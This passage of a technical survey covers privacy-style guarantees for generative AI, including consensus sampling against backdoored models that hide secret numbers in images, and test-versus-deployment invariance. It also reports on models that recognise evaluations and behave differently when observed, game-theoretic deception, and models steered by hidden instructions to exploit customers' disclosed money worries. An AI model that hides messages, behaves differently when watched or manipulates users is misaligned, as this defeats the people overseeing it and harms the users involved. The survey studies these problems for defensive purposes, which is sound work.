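Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the minimum is no larger than either q₁ or q₂, p is at most 1/Z times either one. Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models, so

k = −log₂(1 − total variation).

A total variation of 0.5 gives k = 1 bit, which is a factor of 2. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, each model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise writes the same kinds of text as the other:

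| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never outputs either poem, though both of its parts do. It is twice as likely as either part to produce any other given text, so the bound of 1 bit is exact. Unlike private training, the method requires no added noise.

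Computing Z for a neural network would require summing probabilities over every possible text. A more practical version samples from any model, including one trained on all the data, and rejects an output if its probability is more than 2^k times its probability under either of the two models trained on half the data. It keeps sampling until it accepts an output. If it accepts a fraction ν of samples, the guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν) bits, so rejecting half of them adds one bit to the bound. Vyas and colleagues demonstrated this on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. The model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, and each model trained on half the data reproduced one.

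### Verbatim copying by a near access-free model

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proves that the combined model can still copy a work verbatim. His construction, which builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke, uses a training algorithm that also stores a lookup table. If a prompt describes the ideas of a work in the training data, the model returns that work. Copyright does not protect ideas, so a user could write such a prompt innocently.

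Suppose a poem is in the first half of the data and its ideas are unique. Given a description of those ideas, model 1 outputs the poem with probability 1. Model 2 was not trained on the poem and will almost certainly write something else, but it gives every possible text some probability, say 10⁻³⁰ for this poem. The smaller of the two probabilities is then 10⁻³⁰ for the poem and zero for every other text. Dividing by Z, which is also 10⁻³⁰, gives the poem probability 1.

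This is consistent with the theorem because k depends on the prompt. Here k is about 100 bits, which allows the probability to grow by a factor of 10³⁰. The algorithm guarantees only the k that follows from the distance between the two models, and on this prompt their output distributions barely overlap.

Cohen also shows that a small k for every prompt is not enough when a user can send many prompts. For example, suppose a reference answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and a model answers prompt j with the j-th bit of its training data 55% of the time. The ratio of the model's probability to the reference's is at most 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for any answer, so k is only 0.14. But a user who sends each prompt 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will get a given bit wrong only a few times in a million, and can reconstruct the whole dataset.

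Differential privacy holds however many prompts a user sends, because the guarantee covers the trained model and every answer is post-processing. Near access-freeness bounds each answer separately, so the bound on what a user can extract grows with every prompt.

Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. He also describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that attacked an image generator by repeating a prompt and keeping the picture closest to a target. This raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.40% to 13.64% with the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts designed for the attack. Their program kept a fixed share of the samples instead of using a fixed threshold, so the results are strong but not conclusive evidence against the original method.

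### Clean-room protection

Cohen's own definition covers everything a user does with a model, from the first prompt to the finished work. He borrows the idea of a clean room from cases about reverse engineering, in which a company gives engineers a description of a product but no access to the product itself, so that they cannot copy it.

For each copyrighted work c, the definition considers the same user working with a model trained without c or anything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, in each of these hypothetical settings, the probability that they produce something substantially similar to c, or to any other copyrighted work that the training data gives no access to, is at most β. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real world. The guarantee does not cover a user who sets out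 to copy. Under mild assumptions, the definition excludes the lookup-table model.

Differentially private training meets this definition if no more than one item in the dataset derives from any one copyrighted work. Cohen calls such a dataset golden. Removing c then changes at most one record, and whatever the user does with the model is post-processing. The chance of copying c is therefore at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works that the data give access to, plus β for all the others, gives

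κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

For ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, κ is about 30 million times β. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. If β is one in a billion, the risk of copying is at most 3%, which might be acceptable for something like a wedding toast. If β is one in a million, the formula guarantees nothing, although Cohen's example suggests that the risk would be kept to 10%. He considers the dependence on N too pessimistic because the formula allows for resemblances that will never occur, such as between a photograph of a bird and a Dr. Seuss character.

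The two conditions are also hard to verify. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, which could be enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a large one from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule for who pays when copying occurs. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining it.

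### Consensus sampling

Near access-freeness relies on knowing which model never saw a given work. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a group of models where some are safe but it is not known which. They are concerned with harm that inspecting an output cannot reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a planted weakness in a long program.

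Suppose there are n models and the user expects at least s of them to be safe. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Ask all n models how likely they were to produce y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest answers divided by the average of all n answers. Otherwise, start the next round.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains.

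Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If they give an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two smallest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.015/0.02, or 75%. If a malicious model gives its own output a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it 0.0001 each, the algorithm accepts it only 0.1% of the time. The algorithm would treat a brilliant answer that only one model could have written the same way, because the probabilities don't distinguish it from a malicious one.

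The proof of safety starts with step 1, where the chance of drawing y is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability in step 3 cancels that average, so each round that takes place returns y with probability g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R · g(y).

Now let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and choose any s of the models. For each output in U, g(y) is no larger than the average probability under the chosen models, because g uses the smallest values. Adding up over U gives

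risk of the algorithm ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models).

Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. If each safe model has a risk of one in a million and R = 10, the algorithm's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. The algorithm never uses U, so nobody has to define or recognise an unsafe output.

The guarantee depends on s being right. If two of the three models carry the same backdoor, the safest two include a backdoored model, and the bound may allow the harmful output every time. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, since one prompt often defeats many models. A user could set s to 1, but then a single hostile model could make the algorithm abstain every time by giving zero probability to every output the others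 might produce.

The bound also applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that hostile models can only choose which of R samples from the safe models the user sees, or force an abstention. That choice has R + 1 options, so it can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. One answer therefore cannot leak a whole 67-bit secret, but this limit would not prevent the secret from leaking across 20 answers.

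### The price of disagreement

Let Z be the chance that a round returns an output, which is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 10, this probability is about 0.1% if Z is 0.5 and about 90% if Z is 0.01. Raising R to 230 would reduce the 90% to 10%, but the risk could then be 230 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method gives both a lower worst-case risk factor and fewer abstentions.

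Z depends partly on the overlap between the safe models, which is the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output, summed over all outputs. Hostile models can push Z below that overlap, but if most of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s. For two safe models out of three with an overlap of 0.5, Z is at least 0.25, so the chance of abstaining at R = 10 is at most 5.6%.

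Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two of their three sources were the ordinary model. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures they checked. In this set-up an ordinary picture is accepted 75% of the time and a picture with a hidden number almost never, so Z is about one half. Over 30 prompts, the results were close to what the formula predicts:

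| Rounds R | Predicted abstention | Observed abstention | Pictures with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 0 |

Choosing a source at random would have returned a hidden number a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the true rate under consensus sampling could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The test was also easy because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

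Separately built models may overlap very little, especially on long texts. If two models overlapped by 95% on each word and those overlaps multiplied, their overlap on 200 words would be about 0.004%. Vyas and colleagues found low overlap even between models trained by the same method. Kalai and colleagues suggest using the method for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers, where overlap is more natural. They also suggest letting large models give brief hints to a small trusted model, which writes the answer.

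### A version that never abstains

A variant called reliable consensus sampling, from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), always returns an answer. If all R rounds fail, it keeps the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the highest total.

This weakens the guarantee. The bound on risk becomes

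R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true for a fixed Z, but when Z is 0.01 and R is 10, the term is still 0.9 · ρ. Those are the conditions in which the original algorithm abstains most often, and so in which a user would most want the variant.

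The final step can also favour a hostile model. In the picture experiment, the source with the hidden number gave its own picture a probability of 1, far more than any model gave an ordinary picture, so the final step selects that picture if it is among those kept. With R = 4, the variant would return a hidden number about 4% of the time, mostly when the original algorithm would have abstained.

On the reported figures, the variant answers more often than the original partly by returning more answers from unsafe models. Averaged over many settings with a majority of safe models, the variant had a "safe rate" of 83%, compared with 20% for the original. The safe rate is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so it counts abstentions as failures, and the original abstained in 72% of runs. The remaining runs, which ended with an answer from an unsafe model, made up about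 8% of the total for the original and about 17% for the variant. When the unsafe models colluded, these shares were about 16% and 32%. The unsafe models were simulated, and an answer from one of them need not be harmful.

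## Honesty

A definition of honesty modeled on differential privacy needs two situations in which an AI system should behave almost the same. Existing definitions mostly compare a single statement with the facts or with the speaker's beliefs.

### Facts and beliefs

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
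- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never speaks satisfies all three conditions, so developers also have to require usefulness. A truthful system can still mislead. For example, a chatbot selling a used car might say that the engine passed its last inspection without mentioning that the inspection was six years ago.

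A judge can check a system's truthfulness against the facts without looking inside the system, but checking its honesty requires knowing what it believes, and there is no agreed way to find that out. Evans and colleagues note that a developer who wanted a system to lie could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what it believed. Honesty also has a loophole, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards an AI sales assistant for calling a drug safe and penalises it for contradicting its beliefs, the assistant can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that the drug is safe.

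Evans and colleagues recommend a standard based on truth, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard depends on what current systems can do, so a statement acceptable one year may be negligent a few years later. Somebody still has to decide what is probably false, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whoever does.

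### Bluffing in a war game

Ward and co-authors define deception through behaviour, so that nobody has to read beliefs from a system's internals. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the events and decisions in a game affect each other. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if:

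- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision
- the listener believes the claim, and it is false
- the speaker does not believe the claim.

Someone believes a claim if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had they observed it to be false. A speaker intends an outcome if it is the reason for their choice, meaning that they would be willing to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

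In one example, a general commands an army that is strong with probability 90%. The general knows whether it is strong, but the enemy does not. The general either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The general gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

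In equilibrium the general always defends, and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army gets 2 points by defending, but only 1 by retreating because the enemy then attacks. The enemy has no reason to attack an army that defends, since it is still strong 90% of the time. When the army is weak, this meets all three conditions for deception:

- The general intends to prevent an attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would get 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending, so the general would retreat.
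- The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong. It holds back, as it would after seeing a strong army, and it would have attacked after seeing a weak one.
- The general does not believe that the army is strong, because the general would defend in either case.

The last step is odd because the general can see that the army is weak. But by the behavioural test, the general has no belief about the army's strength, because the information doesn't change what the general does. Similarly, if a chatbot convinces someone of a false historical date, that person has no false belief under this definition unless the date affects one of their decisions.

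Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways to train an agent not to deceive. One removes the agent's influence on the listener during training, so the agent cannot learn to exploit that influence. The other, called shielding, checks each improved policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if it finds any. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, while an agent trained without them learned to bluff.

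In another game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to a listener, who guesses the number. The agent benefits from correct guesses, but one time in ten it would benefit more from a particular wrong guess. The agent could score only by influencing the guess, so removing its influence left it with nothing to learn. With shielding, the agent again learned the best honest policy.

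These experiments are a proof of concept. Each game has a single round, the listener's policy is fixed, and the deception check examines every possible situation, of which the number game has only six. The check also requires knowing the true number, the agent's rewards and how the listener would respond to other information. The designer of a small game knows all of these, but nobody knows them for an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

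The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of deception that doesn't depend on intent. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's, and the receiver then acts rationally on that belief in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the sender. A judge can apply this definition without showing that a system meant to mislead anyone, but still has to know what the system believes.

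| Definition | Requires the facts | Requires the speaker's beliefs | Also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (Evans and colleagues) | Yes | No | Nothing else |
| Honesty (Evans and colleagues) | No | Yes | Nothing else |
| Deception in causal games | Yes | Yes | Listener's beliefs, speaker's intention |
| Deception in *AI Deception* | No | Yes | Listener's beliefs and actions, benefit to speaker |

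### The same behaviour in tests and in use

A definition that compares two settings could avoid both facts and beliefs. Let M(x, test) be a system's response to task x when developers are evaluating it, and M(x, use) its response to the same task in deployment. Call the system (ε, δ)-invariant if, for every task x and every set S of responses,

Pr[M(x, use) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x, test) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two settings swapped.

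This inequality is adapted here from the privacy definition for comparison and is not an established definition of honesty. The closest published condition is in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025), which requires that, given an agent's goals, its behaviour carry almost no information about whether anyone is observing it. For a single system with fixed goals, this means its behaviour has nearly the same distribution with and without an observer.

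Young's condition is an average, so it can miss rare behaviour. The (ε, δ) version covers rare behaviour only if δ is very small. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, a system that never lies in tests can satisfy the bound even if it lies in one of every 1,000 conversations with users, or about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

### What a system can tell about its setting

A system can behave differently in tests than in deployment only if it sees something different. Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns this into a bound in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. If tests and deployment are equally likely, the total variation distance between the distributions of the system's actions in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between everything the system sees and which setting it is in.

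The proof relies on the system's actions depending on the setting only through what the system sees, so the information those actions carry about the setting is at most I. A standard inequality converts this limit into a limit on distance. A distance of at most δ is a (0, δ) bound on the system's behaviour as a whole, though not on each task separately.

Suppose the only clue is a signal that correctly identifies the setting 60% of the time. It carries about 0.020 nats of information, so the distance is at most 0.201. A system that lies whenever the signal indicates deployment will lie 60% of the time in deployment and 40% in tests, a difference of 0.2, so the bound is almost exact. But weak clues add up, and the majority of 25 such independent signals is right about 85% of the time. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound allows any difference.

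The post-processing rule suggests a related guarantee, in which the environment is the randomised algorithm and the setting (test or deployment) is its protected input. If everything the system sees has nearly the same distribution in both settings, as measured by ε and δ, then the system's behaviour is post-processing and satisfies the same bound, however capable the system is. Developers would then have to prove a property of the test environment rather than of the system.

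Santos-Grueiro also bounds the difference in expected harm by multiplying √(2I) by the greatest possible loss. This bound holds only if the same action is equally harmful in both settings, but the paper allows harm to depend on the setting. For example, deleting files from a sandbox may do no damage, so a system that behaves identically in both settings can still cause more harm in deployment.

### Measurements of evaluation awareness

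Current tests are easy to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

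AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cut-off on the score flags evaluation transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than deployment transcripts. A system that used such a cut-off to decide how to behave would be far from invariant.

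These figures depend on the choice of transcripts and questions. The identity of the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every model tested on this point rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Needham and co-authors reported an AUROC of up to 0.83 in 2025, using questions they selected for one model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. They chose questions separately for each model and partly corrected for who wrote the transcripts. The kind of work in a transcript is also a clue to its source, since agents carrying out tasks account for 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluation transcripts.

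The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour. There is some evidence that models do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of being in a test altered its behaviour on safety tasks.

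### What passing a test can show

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that finite behavioural tests cannot establish that a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it follows the intended goals or rules in every situation. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators see the system's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- Systems can respond to clues about whether they are in a test.
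- Some other possible system behaves identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

The two systems then produce every possible set of test results with the same probability, so evaluators can't distinguish them by analyzing the results, however many times they repeat the tests.

The theorem depends most on its third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, evaluators need evidence that rules out the other system, perhaps from its training or internals. A differential privacy proof provides this kind of evidence because it is based on the algorithm's code and so covers datasets that nobody has tested.

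In a simulated navigation task, a program that was safe everywhere failed in 0.009% of test runs, and a program that was safe only under test-like conditions failed in 0.008%. In simulated deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48%. Tests that included the missing conditions would have exposed the difference, but evaluators may not know which conditions their tests are missing.

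### Training a model to ignore the setting

In the work on information about the setting, Santos-Grueiro also tried to make models invariant through training. A small classifier, called a probe, predicts the setting from the model's internal activity. Training then adjusts the model so that the probe fails but the model can still do its task. The experiments used one open model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and covered three kinds of misbehaviour that appeared in only one of two settings: agreeing with a false claim, writing insecure code and revealing a memorised secret.

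The misbehaviour stopped at some strength of training in five of the six combinations of model and misbehaviour. The training had no effect on the sixth, insecure code from the Qwen model. In all three tests on the Llama model, the misbehaviour stopped at one strength but returned at a higher one. The Qwen model kept agreeing with the false claim at strengths where the probe could no longer identify the setting, so a failed probe does not show that the model has lost the information.

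The evidence is also narrow, because each measurement of misbehaviour used one fixed prompt. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the training makes it harder for a model to behave differently in the two settings but cannot guarantee that it won't.

### The consistent liar

Even perfect invariance would not make a system honest. For example, a medical chatbot that exaggerates a drug's benefits in 30% of its answers, both in tests and in deployment, would satisfy the bound with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

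In an example from Young that involves no lying, an AI gardener misunderstands an owner who wants native plants in a natural arrangement, and plants imported tulips in hexagons. It does this whether or not the owner is watching, so it meets the condition that behaviour be independent of observation. Another gardener violates the condition by growing native flowers for the owner's visits and plain grass the rest of the time.

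An honest system can also violate the bound. If someone asks "Is this a test?", a system that knows the answer should say yes in a test and no in deployment. The definition would have to exempt questions like this, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify.

Invariance would still let developers apply test results to deployment. Suppose they try 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no lies. They can then be 95% confident that the system lies on fewer than 0.1% of such tasks in tests. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, it would then lie on at most about 0.12% of them in deployment. The developers would need to recognise lies only in tests, where they can ask questions whose answers they know, but they would learn nothing about questions too hard for them to check.

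Auditing the bound would be difficult. As in a privacy audit, an auditor would look for a kind of response whose frequency differs between the two settings by more than the bound allows. But the auditor cannot stage a deployment, because that would be another test, so the deployment samples have to come from records of real use.

An auditor with access to these records could pick past requests at random and present them again in the format of an ordinary test. If the system had refused 2% of them in deployment and refused 6% in the test, ε would be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, ignoring δ and sampling error. This would show that the developers could not rely on their test results to predict refusals in deployment. It would not prove deception, since changed conditions or limited ability can also make behaviour inconsistent, as *AI Deception* notes.

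Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one. Each request usually occurs only once in deployment, so the auditor can compare averages over many requests but not the two probabilities for each one. In those averages, extra refusals on some requests could cancel out missing refusals on others. If the auditor reproduced the original conversations exactly, the system might not recognise them as a test, and the audit would then miss any change in behaviour that ordinary tests cause. But an exact reproduction would give developers a better idea of how the system behaves with real users.

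## Non-manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes deception as only one kind of manipulation. A definition of non-manipulation therefore has to rule out more than a definition of honesty does.

### Influence and useful advice

The simplest definition modelled on differential privacy would limit influence by requiring a person's choices to have almost the same probabilities whether or not they use the system. With ε = 0.1, a health chatbot could raise the chance that a user with chest pain calls an ambulance from 20% to at most about 22%. A chatbot that gave more effective advice would violate the definition.

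Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by a recommender that encourages them to study more maths.

To separate manipulation from other influence, Carroll and colleagues use four axes:

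- Incentives: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it reasons or plans about how the influence serves some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Incentives and intent are both hard to build into a definition of manipulation. A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but researchers do not agree on how to measure intent.

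Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but do not accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since the target may see exactly what is happening. Using harm as a criterion requires somebody to decide which changes in belief are bad, which is politically contentious on important subjects.

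Developers have the most control over incentives, because they choose what to reward. Two of the main technical proposals therefore change the reward.

### Penalising changes in preferences

A recommender trained to keep people clicking for months can benefit from changing what they like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose scoring each recommendation by three sets of preferences:

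score = (value under current preferences) + ν₁ · (value under initial preferences) + ν₂ · (value under natural preferences).

The "natural" preferences are those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user who joined for cooking videos now mostly watches conspiracy videos. Another conspiracy video may score 0.9 under their current preferences but only 0.1 under their initial ones, so the recommender gains less from having changed their taste.

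In a simulation, adding the penalty to training lowered the recommender's total score under users' current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% of engagement. It raised the score under their initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and under their natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, and they trained the penalized recommender on these same three scores. The improvement therefore shows that the penalty can work when the developer knows how users change.

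The method depends heavily on the baseline. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline discourages a recommender from helping them discover new interests. A random feed is meant to approximate having no recommender, but in the 2023 paper Carroll and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" should mean the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. They add that people's preferences might naturally become more polarised.

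### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to change preferences instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A user's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

Their analysis uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Let A be the system's action, S the user's loyalty to the service, Z the user's preferences and R the reward. The action can affect the reward by two main paths:

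A → S → R

A → Z → R

Loyalty can also affect later preferences. A diagram allows an incentive to control Z exactly when it contains a directed path from A through Z to R. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from A and S into Z when they calculate the reward for training. In place of the preferences that an action a would produce, they use those that a default action ā would produce. The system then maximises

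E[R(a, Z(ā))] instead of E[R(a, Z(a))].

Z(ā) is the same for every action the system considers, so it cannot gain reward by changing the user's preferences.

For example, suppose a user clicks on 60% of cooking videos and 40% of angry political ones, and seeing a political video today raises the chance of clicking on another tomorrow to 90%. An ordinary recommender that plans two days ahead shows politics on both days, because that gives 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected clicks and cooking gives only 1.2. A recommender that plans as if the user's preferences will stay at their current values calculates 0.8 clicks for politics and 1.2 for cooking, so it shows cooking. If the user later develops a taste for politics for some other reason, this recommender can respond, because it starts each new decision from the user's actual preferences at that time.

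The guarantee covers only the system's incentives, so the system may still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning they are unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change them. Preferences would not be stable if the posts a user found most interesting also happened to radicalise them.

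Someone also has to draw the diagram, choose the default action and decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Beyond a single step, developers cannot measure the path-specific effect by experiment without further assumptions, so they need a simulation or a model of how users change.

The original problem with useful advice also returns. A health chatbot helps a patient with chest pain by changing what the patient believes. If the developer treats beliefs as delicate, training doesn't reward the chatbot for convincing the patient to call an ambulance.

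### Who pays for the advice

A narrower definition could protect users from one kind of influence. People expect an adviser to affect what they buy, but the advice shouldn't depend on which seller is paying the adviser. Let M(x, s) be a chatbot's reply to the conversation x when seller s pays. For every conversation x, every two sellers s and t, and every set S of replies, require

Pr[M(x, s) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x, t) ∈ S].

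This inequality is an illustration adapted from the definition of differential privacy, not an established definition of non-manipulation. It doesn't limit how forcefully the chatbot can argue for a laptop with a better battery, as long as the chatbot would argue in nearly the same way no matter who paid.

If users can learn who pays only through the replies, their choices are post-processing of those replies and satisfy the same bound. Suppose Alba and Brock both make laptops, and half of all users choose Alba's when Brock pays. With ε = 0.1, at most about 55% can choose it when Alba pays.

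The bound weakens as a conversation gets longer. Fifty replies with ε = 0.02 each have a total ε of 1 under the basic composition rule. At that total, if 20% of users would choose a laptop when Brock pays, up to 54% could choose it when Alba pays. Advanced composition lowers the total only to about 0.76, with δ at one in a million. Keeping the total to 0.1 under the basic rule would require ε = 0.002 for each reply.

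Computer security has a stricter property called non-interference, which a program satisfies if changing a secret input changes nothing an outsider can observe. For a program with random outputs, this means the output distribution stays exactly the same, so ε = 0. A useful private statistic cannot meet this standard, but good advice doesn't need to depend on who pays. A developer can therefore aim for ε = 0 by keeping all information about sellers' payments away from the program that writes the replies. The developer can then prove the property without understanding the language model.

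OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* makes a promise of this kind: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Even if the promise holds, the labelled advertisements can affect users' choices directly. If a user mentions an advertisement in their next message, it becomes part of the conversation and can affect the reply. Payments could also influence the model's weights if a developer trained the model on which advertisements people clicked.

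Some commercial influence involves no payment to the platform. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that companies can steer a model's answers by tailoring the web content it draws on. A bound on who pays the platform would not cover this.

### Decision robustness

The closest published definition concerns social media feeds. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) considers rules that require a platform to treat two inputs similarly. For example, a rule might require that two users who differ only in sexual orientation see similar advertisements. A feed algorithm is decision-robust for these inputs if the decisions people make after seeing the feeds don't allow anyone to tell with high confidence that the inputs were different.

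The auditor does not need to know what anyone decided, because the inputs can affect decisions only through the feeds. The auditor runs the algorithm on both inputs, estimates the distribution that produced each feed, and fails the platform if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Cen and Shah prove that passing this test gives approximate decision robustness when feeds are long.

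Their guarantee is weaker than an ε-bound for every conversation, since it covers only the pairs the auditor tests and allows differences too small to detect. But the same test can compare a feed with any baseline. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) uses a user-driven baseline, so the choice of baseline isn't left entirely to the platform or the regulator.

### Manipulation that serves every sponsor

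A chatbot that frightens every user into buying a new laptop and then recommends Alba and Brock even-handedly would satisfy the sponsor bound with ε = 0. Adding "nobody pays" to the possible values of s would expose this behaviour if the chatbot stopped frightening users when the payments stopped. It would not expose a chatbot that keeps lonely users talking because the platform charges by the minute. As with the secrets in Pufferfish, the designer has to name each interest that should not affect the replies.

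The bound also forbids some harmless behaviour, such as a shop's assistant openly recommending the shop's own brand. A company could exempt disclosed sales talk, but it would then need a way to tell acceptable sales talk from manipulation.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to draw that line in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They tested 15 language models as customer assistants in 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended by itself, then told it in hidden instructions to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 samples without the hidden instruction. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

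Across nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it. If δ is zero and we ignore sampling error, some model in some scenario must have an ε of at least ln(54.1/13.9), or about 1.36. The instruction had little effect on GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

Jiang and colleagues count a push as exploitative if it uses something the customer disclosed, such as anxiety or lack of money, as a reason or as pressure. To measure targeting, they compare each message with a control that says the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The instruction raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their controls, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. On the same measure, customers who said they understood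 little about the subject were 3.4 points below their controls.

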